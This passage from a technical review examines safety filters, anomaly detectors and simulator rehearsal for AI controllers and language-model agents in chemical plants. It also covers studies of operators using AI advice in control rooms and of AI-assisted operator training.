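Some filters leave every proposal alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe region, then switch to the fallback. This interferes as little as possible in principle, but if the controller keeps pushing toward the edge, the equipment may jerk back and forth between the two. Others change each unsafe proposal by the smallest amount that makes it safe. They use a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the controller proposes $u_{\text{RL}}$, the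 filter solves

$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{RL}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

If the level in a tank must stay below 2 metres, for example, $h$ is 2 minus the level. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 per minute, the level may rise by 0.05 metres a minute when it stands at 1.5 metres, and by 0.01 when it stands at 1.9. If the controller proposes a rise of 0.03, the filter allows it at 1.5 metres and cuts it to 0.01 at 1.9. At 2 metres it permits no rise. A switching filter would allow the full 0.03 up to the limit.

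The guarantee depends on a safe action always being available. If liquid flows in from another unit faster than the outlet can drain it, no setting will satisfy the condition at 1.9 metres, and the filter should have acted much earlier. The difficult part is finding a function that accounts for this. One standard method computes the largest possible safe region numerically, over a grid of states. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a car described by five numbers, so ten grid points for each would give 100,000 states. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* has 41 quantities that change over time, so the same grid would have $10^{41}$ states.

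For large systems, Wang and colleagues recommend learning the safety function with a neural network. This saves work but makes part of the checker a black box. Their comparisons use vehicles, so they don't show how well any of these methods would handle a chemical process. In a plant, safety filters look most promising for small, well-understood parts, such as a single tank or vessel. Operators should know when a filter has changed a recommendation, because a large correction is a sign that the controller has misjudged the situation.

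### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The checks so far examine the proposal. Another check could compare the conditions in which the controller made the proposal with its training data, and withhold the advice if they differ too much. For example, a detector could have flagged the 375 K feed that made one *PC-Gym* controller overreact, without any information about the right response.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

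$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)},$$

where $z$ is the current set of readings, $\mu$ is their average in training, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how they move together. Suppose that in training a reactor averaged 340 K with a standard deviation of 2, and coolant flow averaged 10 units with a standard deviation of 1. The flow normally rose with the temperature, with a correlation of 0.9. A reading of 343 K with a flow of 11.5 has a distance of about 1.5. At 343 K with a flow of 8.5, the distance is 6.7. Each reading alone is unremarkable, but a hot reactor with little coolant is not something the controller has seen.

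*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses this distance to decide when a simulated particle accelerator should switch from an RL controller to a slower, more robust one. A neural network first compressed each measurement of the beam to three numbers. Familiar beams mostly had distances of 2 to 4. As a magnet drifted up to a metre from its usual place, the distance rose to between 5 and 6. The engineer has to set a threshold that avoids switching too readily without leaving the RL controller running for too long after conditions have changed. The test covered only one type of fault in one simulator, and the gap between the two ranges of distances is narrow.

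False alarms are the main drawback. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on simulated robots and simple games. The paper's own detector learned how the state normally changes after each action and flagged changes that didn't fit. With the threshold set to catch 95% of abnormal steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones, the lowest rate of the 15. In a plant that takes one reading a minute, that rate would produce about 184 false flags a day, though many would come in clusters. Operators would soon start ignoring the alarms. The detector also averaged its score over 20 steps, which improved accuracy but delayed the warning.

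Mittag and colleagues also found that tests of detectors can mislead. Eight of the 15 detectors seemed to find anomalies in normal runs because their scores drifted as a run went on. Comparing each score with one from the same moment in a normal run removed the effect. The same precaution makes sense for a batch reactor, because its readings change a lot during a normal batch.

Simple statistics may be enough to detect some faults, including the bad sensor that defeats the two-model design. Vyas and Mercangöz fitted a statistical model to 3,040 samples of normal operation, covering 34 measurements and the outputs of eight controllers. It confirmed a loss of condenser cooling after 1.5 minutes and a biased pressure gauge after 1 minute, because the gauge no longer had its usual relationship to the other readings. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm a fault in a vent valve that deteriorated slowly.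 Such a detector can warn the operator not to trust the advice, but it can't detect a bad recommendation made in familiar conditions.

### Rehearsing a proposal in a simulator

In rehearsal, the system copies the plant's current state into a simulator, applies the proposed action there, and checks the result before anyone applies the action to the plant.

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions. The agents ran a simulated unit that moves liquid from three tanks into a fourth. When a pipe clogged, the right response was to raise the pump's power. One agent proposed actions, the simulator ran them, and a script of fixed rules checked the result. If the proposal failed, another agent revised it using the reasons for the failure.

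Using OpenAI's GPT-4o and a plain-text description of the unit, the system chose all 15 expected actions correctly and needed one revision. With simulation code as the description, the system chose 12 correctly and needed six revisions. With a smaller model, it chose 12 or 13 correctly, depending on the description. The test covered a single fault in a small unit, so the results show mainly that the loop can work.

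The design also has a flaw. Gill and colleagues state in the text that a safety system takes over if the agents can't find a valid action. But in their published pseudocode, when the permitted revisions run out, the program sends the current action to the plant even though it has failed every test. The program should instead stop and leave the decision to the operator and the interlocks.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran a much larger comparison. Without an agent, their simulated acetone plant shut down in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios. Language-model agents then tried to keep it running under five arrangements for checking their proposals. The first accepted any command that the control system could execute. In the second, the language model reviewed its own proposal in a separate call. The third rehearsed proposals for 30 simulated minutes. The fourth applied fixed rules on evidence, authority and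 procedure, so that an agent had to cite real readings to justify an action. The fifth combined the rules with a rehearsal. The table gives the number of shutdowns in 20 scenarios.

| Model | No further check | Language-model review | Rehearsal | Rules | Rules and rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
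| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be chance. The larger differences suggest that checks help most when the agent is weak or acts often, though the check itself isn't always the cause of the improvement. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the Llama model did nothing without the rules but started the spare pump with them, perhaps because the form it had to fill in led it toward a usable command.

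The language-model review is the least convincing of the checks. It made little difference in three of the five rows and coincided with two more shutdowns in each of the other two. A model that reviews its own output can repeat its mistake, just as a bad reading from a shared sensor can cause errors in both models that use it.

In the case of the leaking drum, rehearsal led to a lower plant throughput and a higher temperature set point, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. But the conditions were ideal because the simulator was an exact copy of the "plant", including its hidden faults. A real plant differs from its model, and its state has to be estimated from imperfect instruments. The rehearsal also covered only 30 minutes, so it could miss harm that took longer to develop.

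The simulated plant's clock stopped while the agents and checks worked, but a real plant would keep running while the operator waited for advice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the process determines how long the agents may take. With rehearsal, the GPT-5 nano agent that decided repeatedly took an average of 167 seconds per decision, against 21 without a check. That would use more than a third of the earlier 480-second time budget before the operator saw the advice. Qwen3 8B took 336 seconds. In the scenario where the pump returning liquid to the column fails, the plant shuts down 6.9 minutes after the fault if nobody acts. If detection takes 2 minutes, as it did in a separate test, about 294 seconds remain, and the average Qwen3 decision would come too late. Faster computers would help, as would rehearsing common faults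 in advance.

Sometimes the checker should reject every proposal. In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz tested a list of single actions and found none that kept the plant within its safe limits. Combinations of actions might have worked, but a checker would have been right to reject each single action. The operator's screen therefore needs to show clearly when the system has no acceptable recommendation, and early enough for the operator to shut the plant down in an orderly way.

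## Advising operators during a plant upset

A recommendation that passes every check can still fail to help, because the operator has to notice it, understand it and act on it in time during an upset. Much of the evidence on how people respond to a learned controller's advice comes from one experiment on the simulated formaldehyde plant. People who received advice took their first action much sooner, but the plant ended up in about the same condition. They also scored lower on one test of situation awareness, though that test was not quite fair to them.

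### The formaldehyde experiment

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the full design. Ninety-two volunteers took part, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with some PhD candidates and professors. Their average age was 25. Each watched a five-minute video and trained for 30 to 45 minutes, then ran the plant from three screens. One screen gave an overview, another showed a section of the plant in detail, and the third held the alarm list and whatever help the group received. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups:

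| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unranked | On paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each group had one more feature than the group before it, so comparing groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the advice.

Everyone handled the same three faults in the same order, with 15 to 18 minutes for each:

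1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure falls. The operator has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow.
2. The main nitrogen source fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and adjust the pump's power in the meantime to slow the fall in pressure.
3. A temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section and an alarm flood follows. Adjusting the cooling water doesn't solve the problem, so the operator calls a supervisor, who says that it needs a field operator. Until the repair is done, the person in the control room tries to keep the reactor from overheating.

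Group 4's screen had an extra box that showed the probable cause of the fault and a shortened procedure. Where a step needed a setting, the box showed the learned controller's value, provided it lay within the influence diagram's range. Participants pressed a button to acknowledge a suggestion, and the button blinked when the suggestion changed. They could also ignore the box and use the ordinary procedures.

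### Quicker first actions

Reaction time in this experiment means the time to the first control action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual. The averages for groups 3 and 4 were:

| Fault | Without AI advice | With AI advice | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| Nitrogen source | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| Temperature control, with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s | No |

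Part of the gain may have come from an earlier warning rather than from the advice itself. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the box could show the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a fifth group that received the warning without the recommendation.

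In the first scenario, operators with advice started adjusting the valve 169 seconds sooner on average than those without it, but finished only 80 seconds sooner. The finishing time matters more when a vessel is approaching its limit. As the earlier time budget showed, the average time to the last adjustment was 259 seconds with advice and 339 without. The advised group spent an average of about 150 seconds between their first and last actions, compared with about 60 for the other group. They may have kept making adjustments because the recommended value changed with the state of the plant. Another possible reason is that people who started early felt less need to hurry.

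That 80-second difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit. The difference was about half a standard deviation, and a study with 23 people in each group has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. For the same reason, the other null results don't rule out real effects.

### The plant fared about the same

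Abbas and colleagues scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the three scenarios. People with AI advice were faster than those without it, triggered fewer alarms and set values closer to those in the written procedure. But the two groups did nearly equally well at recovering the plant, and the consequences, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly as serious in one group as in the other.

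Overall performance during the alarm flood did not differ between the groups. Abbas and colleagues observed that people with the AI then had trouble recovering the plant and following the exact recommended value. This is disappointing, because operators most need help during a flood. However, nobody could repair this fault from the control room, so until the field operator fixed it, even perfect advice could only have limited the damage.

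The "overall performance" measure is also a poor guide to safety. Amazu and colleagues based it on recovery time, rating the fastest quarter of participants "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor". Half of the participants would therefore be rated "poor" even if all of them saved the plant.

Abbas and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about overall performance. Its comparison of the groups reports higher performance without AI, but its discussion reports higher performance with AI. It also defines the measure first by recovery time and elsewhere by how correctly the participant stabilised the system. The consequences, which were nearly equal between the groups, are easier to interpret. They suggest that advice gave these participants extra time but did not lead to better outcomes.

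### Workload and pupils

The overall NASA-TLX workload score did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4, but frustration was lower with the AI. The advice may have saved people from searching through procedures while alarms were sounding, without much reducing their total work.

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of strain in 41 of the participants. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the AI group's were narrower. In the first scenario, for example, the average baseline-adjusted diameter was about 3.3 with advice and 3.6 without (p = 0.003). Adjusted pulse rates were also lower with advice, at 74 beats a minute against 83 in the first scenario, but the difference across scenarios was not significant. Skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly either.

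The pupil result is probably weaker than its p-value suggests. The analysis treated 91 measurements from at most 41 people as independent, although measurements from the same person tend to be similar. Pupils also respond to light, and the AI group looked at a different part of the screen. The result is consistent with a lower mental load, but it would be hard to base a control-room decision on it.

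### Did people understand less?

The awareness scores are the most worrying result for anyone introducing an adviser. Awareness was significantly lower with the AI when measured by questions during the task (SPAM), but did not differ significantly when people rated their own awareness afterwards (SART). Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues suggest in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that awareness may fall because people come to rely too much on the system's guidance.

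This explanation is plausible, and SPAM is normally the better of the two measures. But this version left more room for judgement than standard SPAM, which scores correctness and speed. A researcher asked three questions during each scenario, usually in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, and the participant answered while thinking aloud. The researcher graded each answer from 1 to 5.

The groups also faced different questions. To test perception, the researchers asked people without the AI which of two alarms they should verify first, and why. The question listed for people with the AI was what the decision support system was about. To test understanding, the researchers asked the group without the AI why an alarm had sounded and what they intended to do. They asked the AI group what the suggestion was about, and whether it was clear what they should do and why. Only the third question,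 about what would happen next in the plant, was the same for everyone.

A lower score with the AI could therefore mean that people understood the plant less well, or that they had trouble describing the advice. The researchers also knew which group they were grading, because the questions differed between groups. Comparing only the answers to the third question would be fairer, and would test the part of awareness that matters most if the advice suddenly stopped.

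SART has a different weakness. Amazu and colleagues calculated it as

$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S),$$

where $U$ is how well people feel they understand the situation, $D$ is how much attention it demands, and $S$ is how much attention they give it. Suppose someone without advice scores 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply. The result is 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. If advice makes the task easier and the person pays less attention, demand might fall to 9 and supply to 15, and the result would still be 21. The unchanged score would hide the loss of attention, which is just what a study of AI advice needs to detect.

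Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that the AI increased situation awareness. But in their comparison of the groups, the group with the AI scored lower on both SART and SPAM, and the paper's discussion is consistent with this. The abstract is therefore unreliable on this point. The results raise concern that the AI reduced awareness, but they don't establish how large the loss was or whether all of it was real.

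The papers also report different numbers of participants. Amazu and colleagues' 2025 analysis gives four groups of 23, and the 2024 description of the design gives 23 per group in some places and 20 in another. Its questionnaire results cover 21 people per group, after excluding two from each for missing data. Abbas and colleagues count 47 participants but list groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Because missing data can change who is included in each analysis, results from different papers on the experiment may describe slightly different sets of people.

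### What people did with the advice box

Eye-tracking showed that people used the same screen in very different ways. Abbas and colleagues compared four members of the AI group after the first critical alarm. One followed only the AI's procedure, and another looked at both the procedure and the recommended value. A third used only the ordinary on-screen procedures, and the fourth switched between these and the AI's procedure. A designer can't assume that an operator has read a recommendation just because it was on the screen.

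Some participants missed suggestions even though the acknowledgement button blinked, and in an alarm flood a blinking button competes with many other signals. Placing the advice beside the alarm or equipment it concerns would help, as would drawing attention to it only when the recommended action changes. A change in recommended flow from 5.6 to 5.7 shouldn't trigger the same signal as a switch from "adjust the valve" to "start the backup". The screen should also show when the advice last changed, so that operators who have been busy elsewhere can tell whether their plan is out of date.

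Others skipped the acknowledgement, so counting button presses would give a plant a misleading measure of how often people took the advice. Abbas and colleagues also compared the settings people entered with the recommended ones, which works better. People who stayed closer to the recommended value tended to recover the plant faster. This doesn't prove that following the advice caused it, because more capable participants may have been better at both.

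The most serious problem was that operators stopped using the advice after it disagreed with the written procedure. Such disagreements were inherent in the design, because the procedure gave a fixed value based on average conditions, whereas the learned controller calculated a value for the current state of the plant. If the procedure specifies a flow of 5 cubic metres an hour and the controller calculates 5.6, both may be reasonable, but an operator who sees two numbers and no explanation has good reason to choose the one that management has approved.

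Engineers could prevent much of this by writing a range into the procedure and having the adviser choose a value within it. The box could then display the relevant step, the permitted range and the recommended value together. If the procedure and the adviser still disagree, engineers should run both through a simulator to find out which is right before the system goes into service. An operator who has to resolve the disagreement during an upset loses time that the advice was supposed to save.

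Participants still wanted the full procedures. In the first scenario, the AI group rated them about as highly as the group without AI did (4.26 and 4.23). Amazu and colleagues suggest that the short version was not enough and that people may not have trusted the AI at first. In the second scenario, the group with paper procedures and ranked alarms rated its procedures 4.57, significantly higher than the AI group's 3.98. This difference doesn't show that participants preferred paper to AI, because they rated only how helpful the procedures were, and some members of the AI group didn't use them.

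People who trusted the AI more tended to react faster, and those who thought it important to validate its advice tended to open more of the detailed equipment displays. These patterns are plausible but could be due to chance, because Abbas and colleagues looked at many measures and reported correlations above 0.4. With 25 people, two unrelated measures will reach that level about one time in 20. Thirty unrelated measures form 435 pairs, so around 20 would reach it by chance.

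Participants who acknowledged the AI's suggestions more often had higher SPAM scores, but this may not mean that attention to the advice improves awareness. Two of the three SPAM questions for this group were about the advice, so people who paid attention to it would naturally do better on them.

Abbas and colleagues also compared three pairs of individuals. In one pair, the person who relied on the AI's procedure recovered faster and performed better than the one who followed the recommended values more closely. In another, the person who used the values was faster and more aware than the one who relied on the ordinary procedures, but felt a heavier workload. These comparisons involve only six people, chosen for their different habits, so they can suggest questions for a larger experiment but can't answer them. They do give a reason not to judge an operator's skill by how closely the operator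 follows the recommended values.

### Sending the advice to a supervisor

Abbas and colleagues propose giving the recommendations to a supervisor, so that busy operators don't have another box to read. The supervisor would look at the state of the whole system, decide what to correct, and give each operator the information they need. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

The third scenario suggests where giving the advice to a supervisor might be useful. The participant tried to solve the problem from the control room, failed, and then learned from the supervisor that it needed someone in the field. A supervisor who received an early diagnosis could have sent that person sooner. Supervisors are also well placed to notice when two operators are about to make conflicting changes. But for a quick adjustment to one valve, passing the advice through a supervisor adds a conversation and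 a chance of mishearing the number.

The operator also needs to know the reasons for the supervisor's advice. An instruction like "Set the nitrogen to 5.6" is hard to question when it comes from a supervisor. If the supervisor says "The pressure control seems to have failed, so set the nitrogen to 5.6", the operator can check whether the valve is really stuck. An operator who sees a flow meter reading that contradicts the diagnosis should say so before touching the valve.

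It is harder to decide how much the supervisor should learn about the operator. Abbas and colleagues' wider system also uses plant and screen logs to estimate whether an operator is likely to fail, and they warn that disclosing a person's state raises ethical issues. Telling a supervisor that someone is overloaded could bring help in time, but the estimate may be wrong and could still end up in a performance review.

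The logs include how many procedures an operator opens and how often they switch equipment to manual, and an operator who knows that such behaviour feeds a score may avoid opening a procedure they need. So by default the supervisor should see only the state of the plant and the outstanding tasks, which are usually enough to decide whether to send help. If managers also want to show the supervisor an estimate of the operator's state, they should show the operator the same estimate and agree in advance who else may see it, how long to keep it and whether it may ever count against anyone.

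### Pointing to the right procedure

Nuclear plants have separate procedures for many kinds of abnormal event, and an operator has to combine symptoms from several displays to choose the right one. 謝 (Hsieh, 2010), in *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*, built a system to help operators make that choice. Hsieh collected the symptoms from interviews, observation and the procedures themselves, and wrote rules that connected them to the likely procedure.

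The system reduced decision time by about 25% and raised accuracy by about 18%. Participants also made fewer errors and reported a lower mental workload. They were 32 graduate students who had backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators and who trained and passed a qualification test before the experiment, according to Abbas and colleagues' summary of a later article on the system by Hsieh and others.

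This is evidence for decision support but not for a learned controller, because the system used readable rules. It also avoided the conflict that led people to abandon the advice in the formaldehyde experiment, because it recommended an approved procedure, which the operator could open and compare with the symptoms. The operator could still open the wrong procedure and follow it for some time before noticing. A system like Hsieh's would be a sensible first step for a plant whose procedures are good but hard to search. The plant could add a learned controller later for the few steps that need a precise value.

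Other nuclear designs are more ambitious. Abbas and colleagues describe one, by Kang and Lee, that cut the number of operator tasks in the first phase of an emergency by 95% in scenario tests. That figure doesn't measure how well operators would perform the remaining tasks, or whether they would notice a mistake in the work the system had taken over.

*NuHF-Claw* (2026) presents a system of cooperating AI agents that helps operators use procedures in digital nuclear control rooms and constrains the agents according to risk. These constraints are attractive because a step that is harmless when an operator has plenty of time may be dangerous when they are overloaded. However, the architecture is only a description of how the support would reach the operator. Testing whether it helps would require trained crews to work with and without it, as in Hsieh's comparison, and some trials should include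 a wrong recommendation.

### Giving a choice of actions

The advisers described so far give the operator a single answer, but an adviser can also offer several good actions and let the operator choose. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested such a system in a large study in which people played a simple wildfire game. At each turn, the system used an AI agent to select a subset of the available actions, and the player picked one of them.

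A parameter, $\varepsilon$, controls how much the set of actions is narrowed. The set can range from a single action, in which case the AI in effect plays the game, to every action, in which case the person plays without help. A designer who picks the width with the best average result should do at least as well as either the person or the AI alone. The study's results suggest that the combination can do better than both, because people sometimes know something that the AI has missed.

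The guarantee covers only average performance, which isn't enough for a reactor, because a strategy with an excellent average can still cause an occasional explosion. The paper recommends extending the method to account for safety before anyone uses it where the stakes are high. The system also used the same $\varepsilon$ in every state of the game, whereas a plant adviser should probably offer a wider choice when it is less sure of the diagnosis. The method works only with discrete actions, so a flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour would have to become a short list such as 4, 5, 6 and 7.

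In the game, players could choose only from the reduced set. A control room shouldn't copy this restriction without an override, because the correct action might be missing from the set. If a faulty sensor gives the AI a wrong reading, every option it offers could be wrong, even when the operator knows the right response from another gauge.

### GridOptions in a working control room

Grid operators in the Netherlands already use a tool that presents a set of options. TenneT, which runs the country's high-voltage grid, built the tool, GridOptions, to deal with congestion. Congestion occurs when a power line would have to carry more than its safe limit. Operators can relieve it by paying power stations to change their output. Changing how lines connect inside a substation, so that the power takes a different route, costs much less.

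The number of combinations makes good routes hard to find by hand. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the tool searches for them in a part of the grid with nine controllable substations:

1. A fast, approximate calculation finds the load on each line for every permitted arrangement at each time of the next day. It covers both normal operation and the loss of any one component.
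2. The program keeps arrangements that stay within limits for long periods, so that operators won't have to switch constantly.
3. It searches for good sequences of arrangements through the day, and repeats the search with many different priorities.
4. It groups similar sequences and picks a few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. The operators' usual, more accurate power-flow software checks these, and a dashboard shows the results.

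In the third step, the program gives each sequence a total cost,

$$C = \sum_k w_k c_k,$$

where each $c_k$ is the cost on one objective, such as line loading or the amount of switching, and $w_k$ is the weight of that objective. To take an invented case, plan A needs no switching but loads a line to 98% of its limit, while plan B switches twice and brings the load down to 85%. With a weight of 0.9 on loading and 0.1 on each switch, plan A costs 0.88 and plan B costs 0.97. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, plan A costs 0.96 and plan B costs 0.87, so the preferred plan changes. Instead of fixing the weights in advance, the program tries many sets of them and lets the operator judge whether the extra margin is worth the switching.

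According to these calculations, fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. TenneT calls the tool AI, but it searches for plans using known physical equations and does not learn a control policy. Engineers can therefore recalculate the effect of any option, which is much harder with a learned controller's prediction.

The first version in service offers a narrower range of plans than the search can produce. Viebahn and colleagues were concerned that a new set of plans every day would overload the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The full search also took too long. TenneT therefore runs it in the background for past days, discusses promising plans with the operators and updates a shortlist about once a month. The tool recalculates the effects of the shortlisted plans each day.

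In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. Two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Their trust in AI tools was moderate, averaging 69 out of 100, and they had little previous experience with such tools.

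Three of them also rated usability, which averaged 92 out of 100, and workload, which was 0. However, the evaluators had picked two of the three because they had done very well on the earlier tasks. A workload of zero also suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how the tool would perform under pressure. Two of the five evaluators worked for TenneT, and there was no comparison with operators who didn't have the tool.

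Viebahn and colleagues argue that showing the evidence for and against a range of options reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI, but their evaluation can't confirm this because it included no case in which the tool offered a poor plan. Operators sometimes skipped the final view, which shows exactly which switches to change, because they already knew the plans. The fixed shortlist is meant to make the plans familiar, which saves time, but familiarity could also lead operators to miss a change in a plan they believe they know by heart.

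*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) suggests alerting operators when the tool recommends an action they haven't seen before, and adding questions about whether a recommendation fits what they know. An alert for changes to a familiar plan would be just as useful. Both alerts would let operators move quickly through routine cases and slow down for the others.

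GridOptions users work on the next day's grid the evening before and can wait an hour for results, which is usually too long for operators in a chemical plant upset. If an operator needs 30 seconds to assess each option, three options would take 90 seconds, about a fifth of the earlier 480-second time budget, and 20 would take ten minutes, which exceeds it. In a fast upset, an operator can probably use two or three options at most. Engineers should choose clearly different ones, because similar options, such as four slightly different pump settings, only add reading. For instance, when the nitrogen supply to the formaldehyde plant's tank fails, the screen might show the predicted tank pressure for lowering the pump's power and for stopping production.

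## Training operators with a learned controller

In a simulator, an operator can spend half an hour studying a recommendation that they would have only 30 seconds to weigh during an upset. Training is also the use with the least direct hazard, because the controller acts on a simulated plant, so its mistakes can't injure anyone or damage the real one. However, an operator could learn a bad habit in training and take it back to the control room.

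Trainees can pick up bad habits from both the simulator and the controller. If the simulator's valves always respond at once but the plant's sometimes stick, trainees may learn to make a change without checking that it took effect. The *PC-Gym* controller that learned only to follow its concentration set points neglected the temperature limits, and a trainee who copied it would learn to neglect them too.

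Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, found similar effects among medical students learning to remove a simulated brain tumour. An AI-enhanced curriculum changed many aspects of their performance that it wasn't meant to teach. The students damaged less healthy tissue, but their hand movements and rate of tumour removal got worse. Being slower and safer may be a good trade in surgery, but the curriculum's designers hadn't chosen it. Trainees may also learn to wait for advice, which becomes a problem when none arrives.

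### A predictive controller as the expert

The *Shadow operator* paper describes training for operators of air-separation plants, which cool air until it liquefies and distil it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. A model predictive controller (MPC) serves as the expert. At every step, it makes a new plan from the plant's current state, and the trainee can learn from the first move in that plan, which is what an expert would do now. The controller therefore has an expert move for whatever state the trainee has put the plant in.

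The paper builds five training modes on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. In a control room, remembering might mean knowing which valve affects oxygen purity, and applying might mean using it to restore purity. Evaluating would include judging whether someone else's move was good, which is most of the job for an operator who supervises an automatic controller.

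The paper also uses learning curves, which plot performance against practice. People improve at almost any simulator as they get used to its screens and scenarios, so a rising curve alone doesn't show how much the expert moves contributed. To measure that, researchers need a second group that practises for just as long without the expert moves.

Because this controller is model-based, an instructor can look up the reasons for a move. Suppose a trainee asks why it reduced the air feed so slowly. The instructor can open the forecast, see that a faster cut would have pushed the oxygen below its purity limit, and rerun the case to show this. A neural network trained by RL gives only the move. The instructor can run the trainee's choice and the network's choice from the same state and compare the results, but has to work out why one was better. If the instructor can't explain the difference, the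 trainee should treat the move as an example to investigate rather than a rule to memorise.

People can learn from a network that explains nothing in words. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. The researchers kept only concepts that were new compared with human games and that they could teach to another AI. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with some of AlphaZero's continuations, and all four did better than they had at the start. The sample was tiny, the learners were exceptional, and chess players can see the whole state of the game, unlike operators of a plant. Choosing a few clear examples of one idea would still suit operator training, provided a process engineer checks the idea first.

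A good controller can be a poor model for people to copy. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an expert network to fly a racing drone, and had to reward it for avoiding speeds, tilts and turns that a novice couldn't follow. A plant controller that adjusts eight valves every ten seconds would also be too hard for an operator to copy. Engineers could retrain it with a penalty for frequent changes and accept slightly worse control in exchange for moves that a person can make.

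### Ways to use it in the simulator

The simplest way to train operators with a learned controller is to have them watch it handle an upset, ideally predicting each move before they see it. This shows them how to recover well from faults, including ones that the plant's staff have never seen. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) gives some support for learning from worked examples. People who had full AI assistance on 15 cancer-diagnosis cases were right on 87.7% of later cases without it, compared with 77.8% for people who never had it. A reduced version, which highlighted nodules and gave a probability of cancer, raised later accuracy to 82.4%. But each case was a separate image-reading task, whereas an operator's early actions change the problem they face next.

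Hints leave more of the work to the trainee than full answers do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Ordinary access to GPT-4 improved practice scores by 48% but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. So an instructor's system might first give the hint "compare the two flow readings", and name the failed meter only if the trainee is still stuck.

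Hints should fade as the trainee improves. Wang, Gu and colleagues' coach does this by blending the learner's command with the expert's:

$$a = \lambda\,a_{\text{expert}} + (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}},$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (full override). If a trainee sets a flow of 4 and the expert would set 5.6, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives 4.8. The coach learned by RL to adjust $\lambda$ to the learner's estimated skill and to the moment, and its training rewarded improvements in a simulated learner's skill rather than good flying with help.

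In the experiment, 33 people flew two laps alone, practised for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches, and flew two more laps alone. Lap times fell by 27.9% with the adaptive coach, by 11.3% with a coach whose help faded on a fixed schedule, and by 6.2% with a copilot that only prevented mistakes. Only the improvement with the adaptive coach was statistically significant. Direct comparisons with the other coaches had p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, which do not support the claim in the paper's abstract of significant gains over them. With 11 people per coach, the result is promising but not conclusive.

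Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Proximal State Nudging* that when control is blended, people may be unable to tell their own inputs from the automatic corrections. In plant training, a trainee who sets a flow of 4 that the controller silently raises to 4.8 may conclude that 4 was right. Written hints avoid this problem, and plant operators usually have time to read them, unlike drone pilots.

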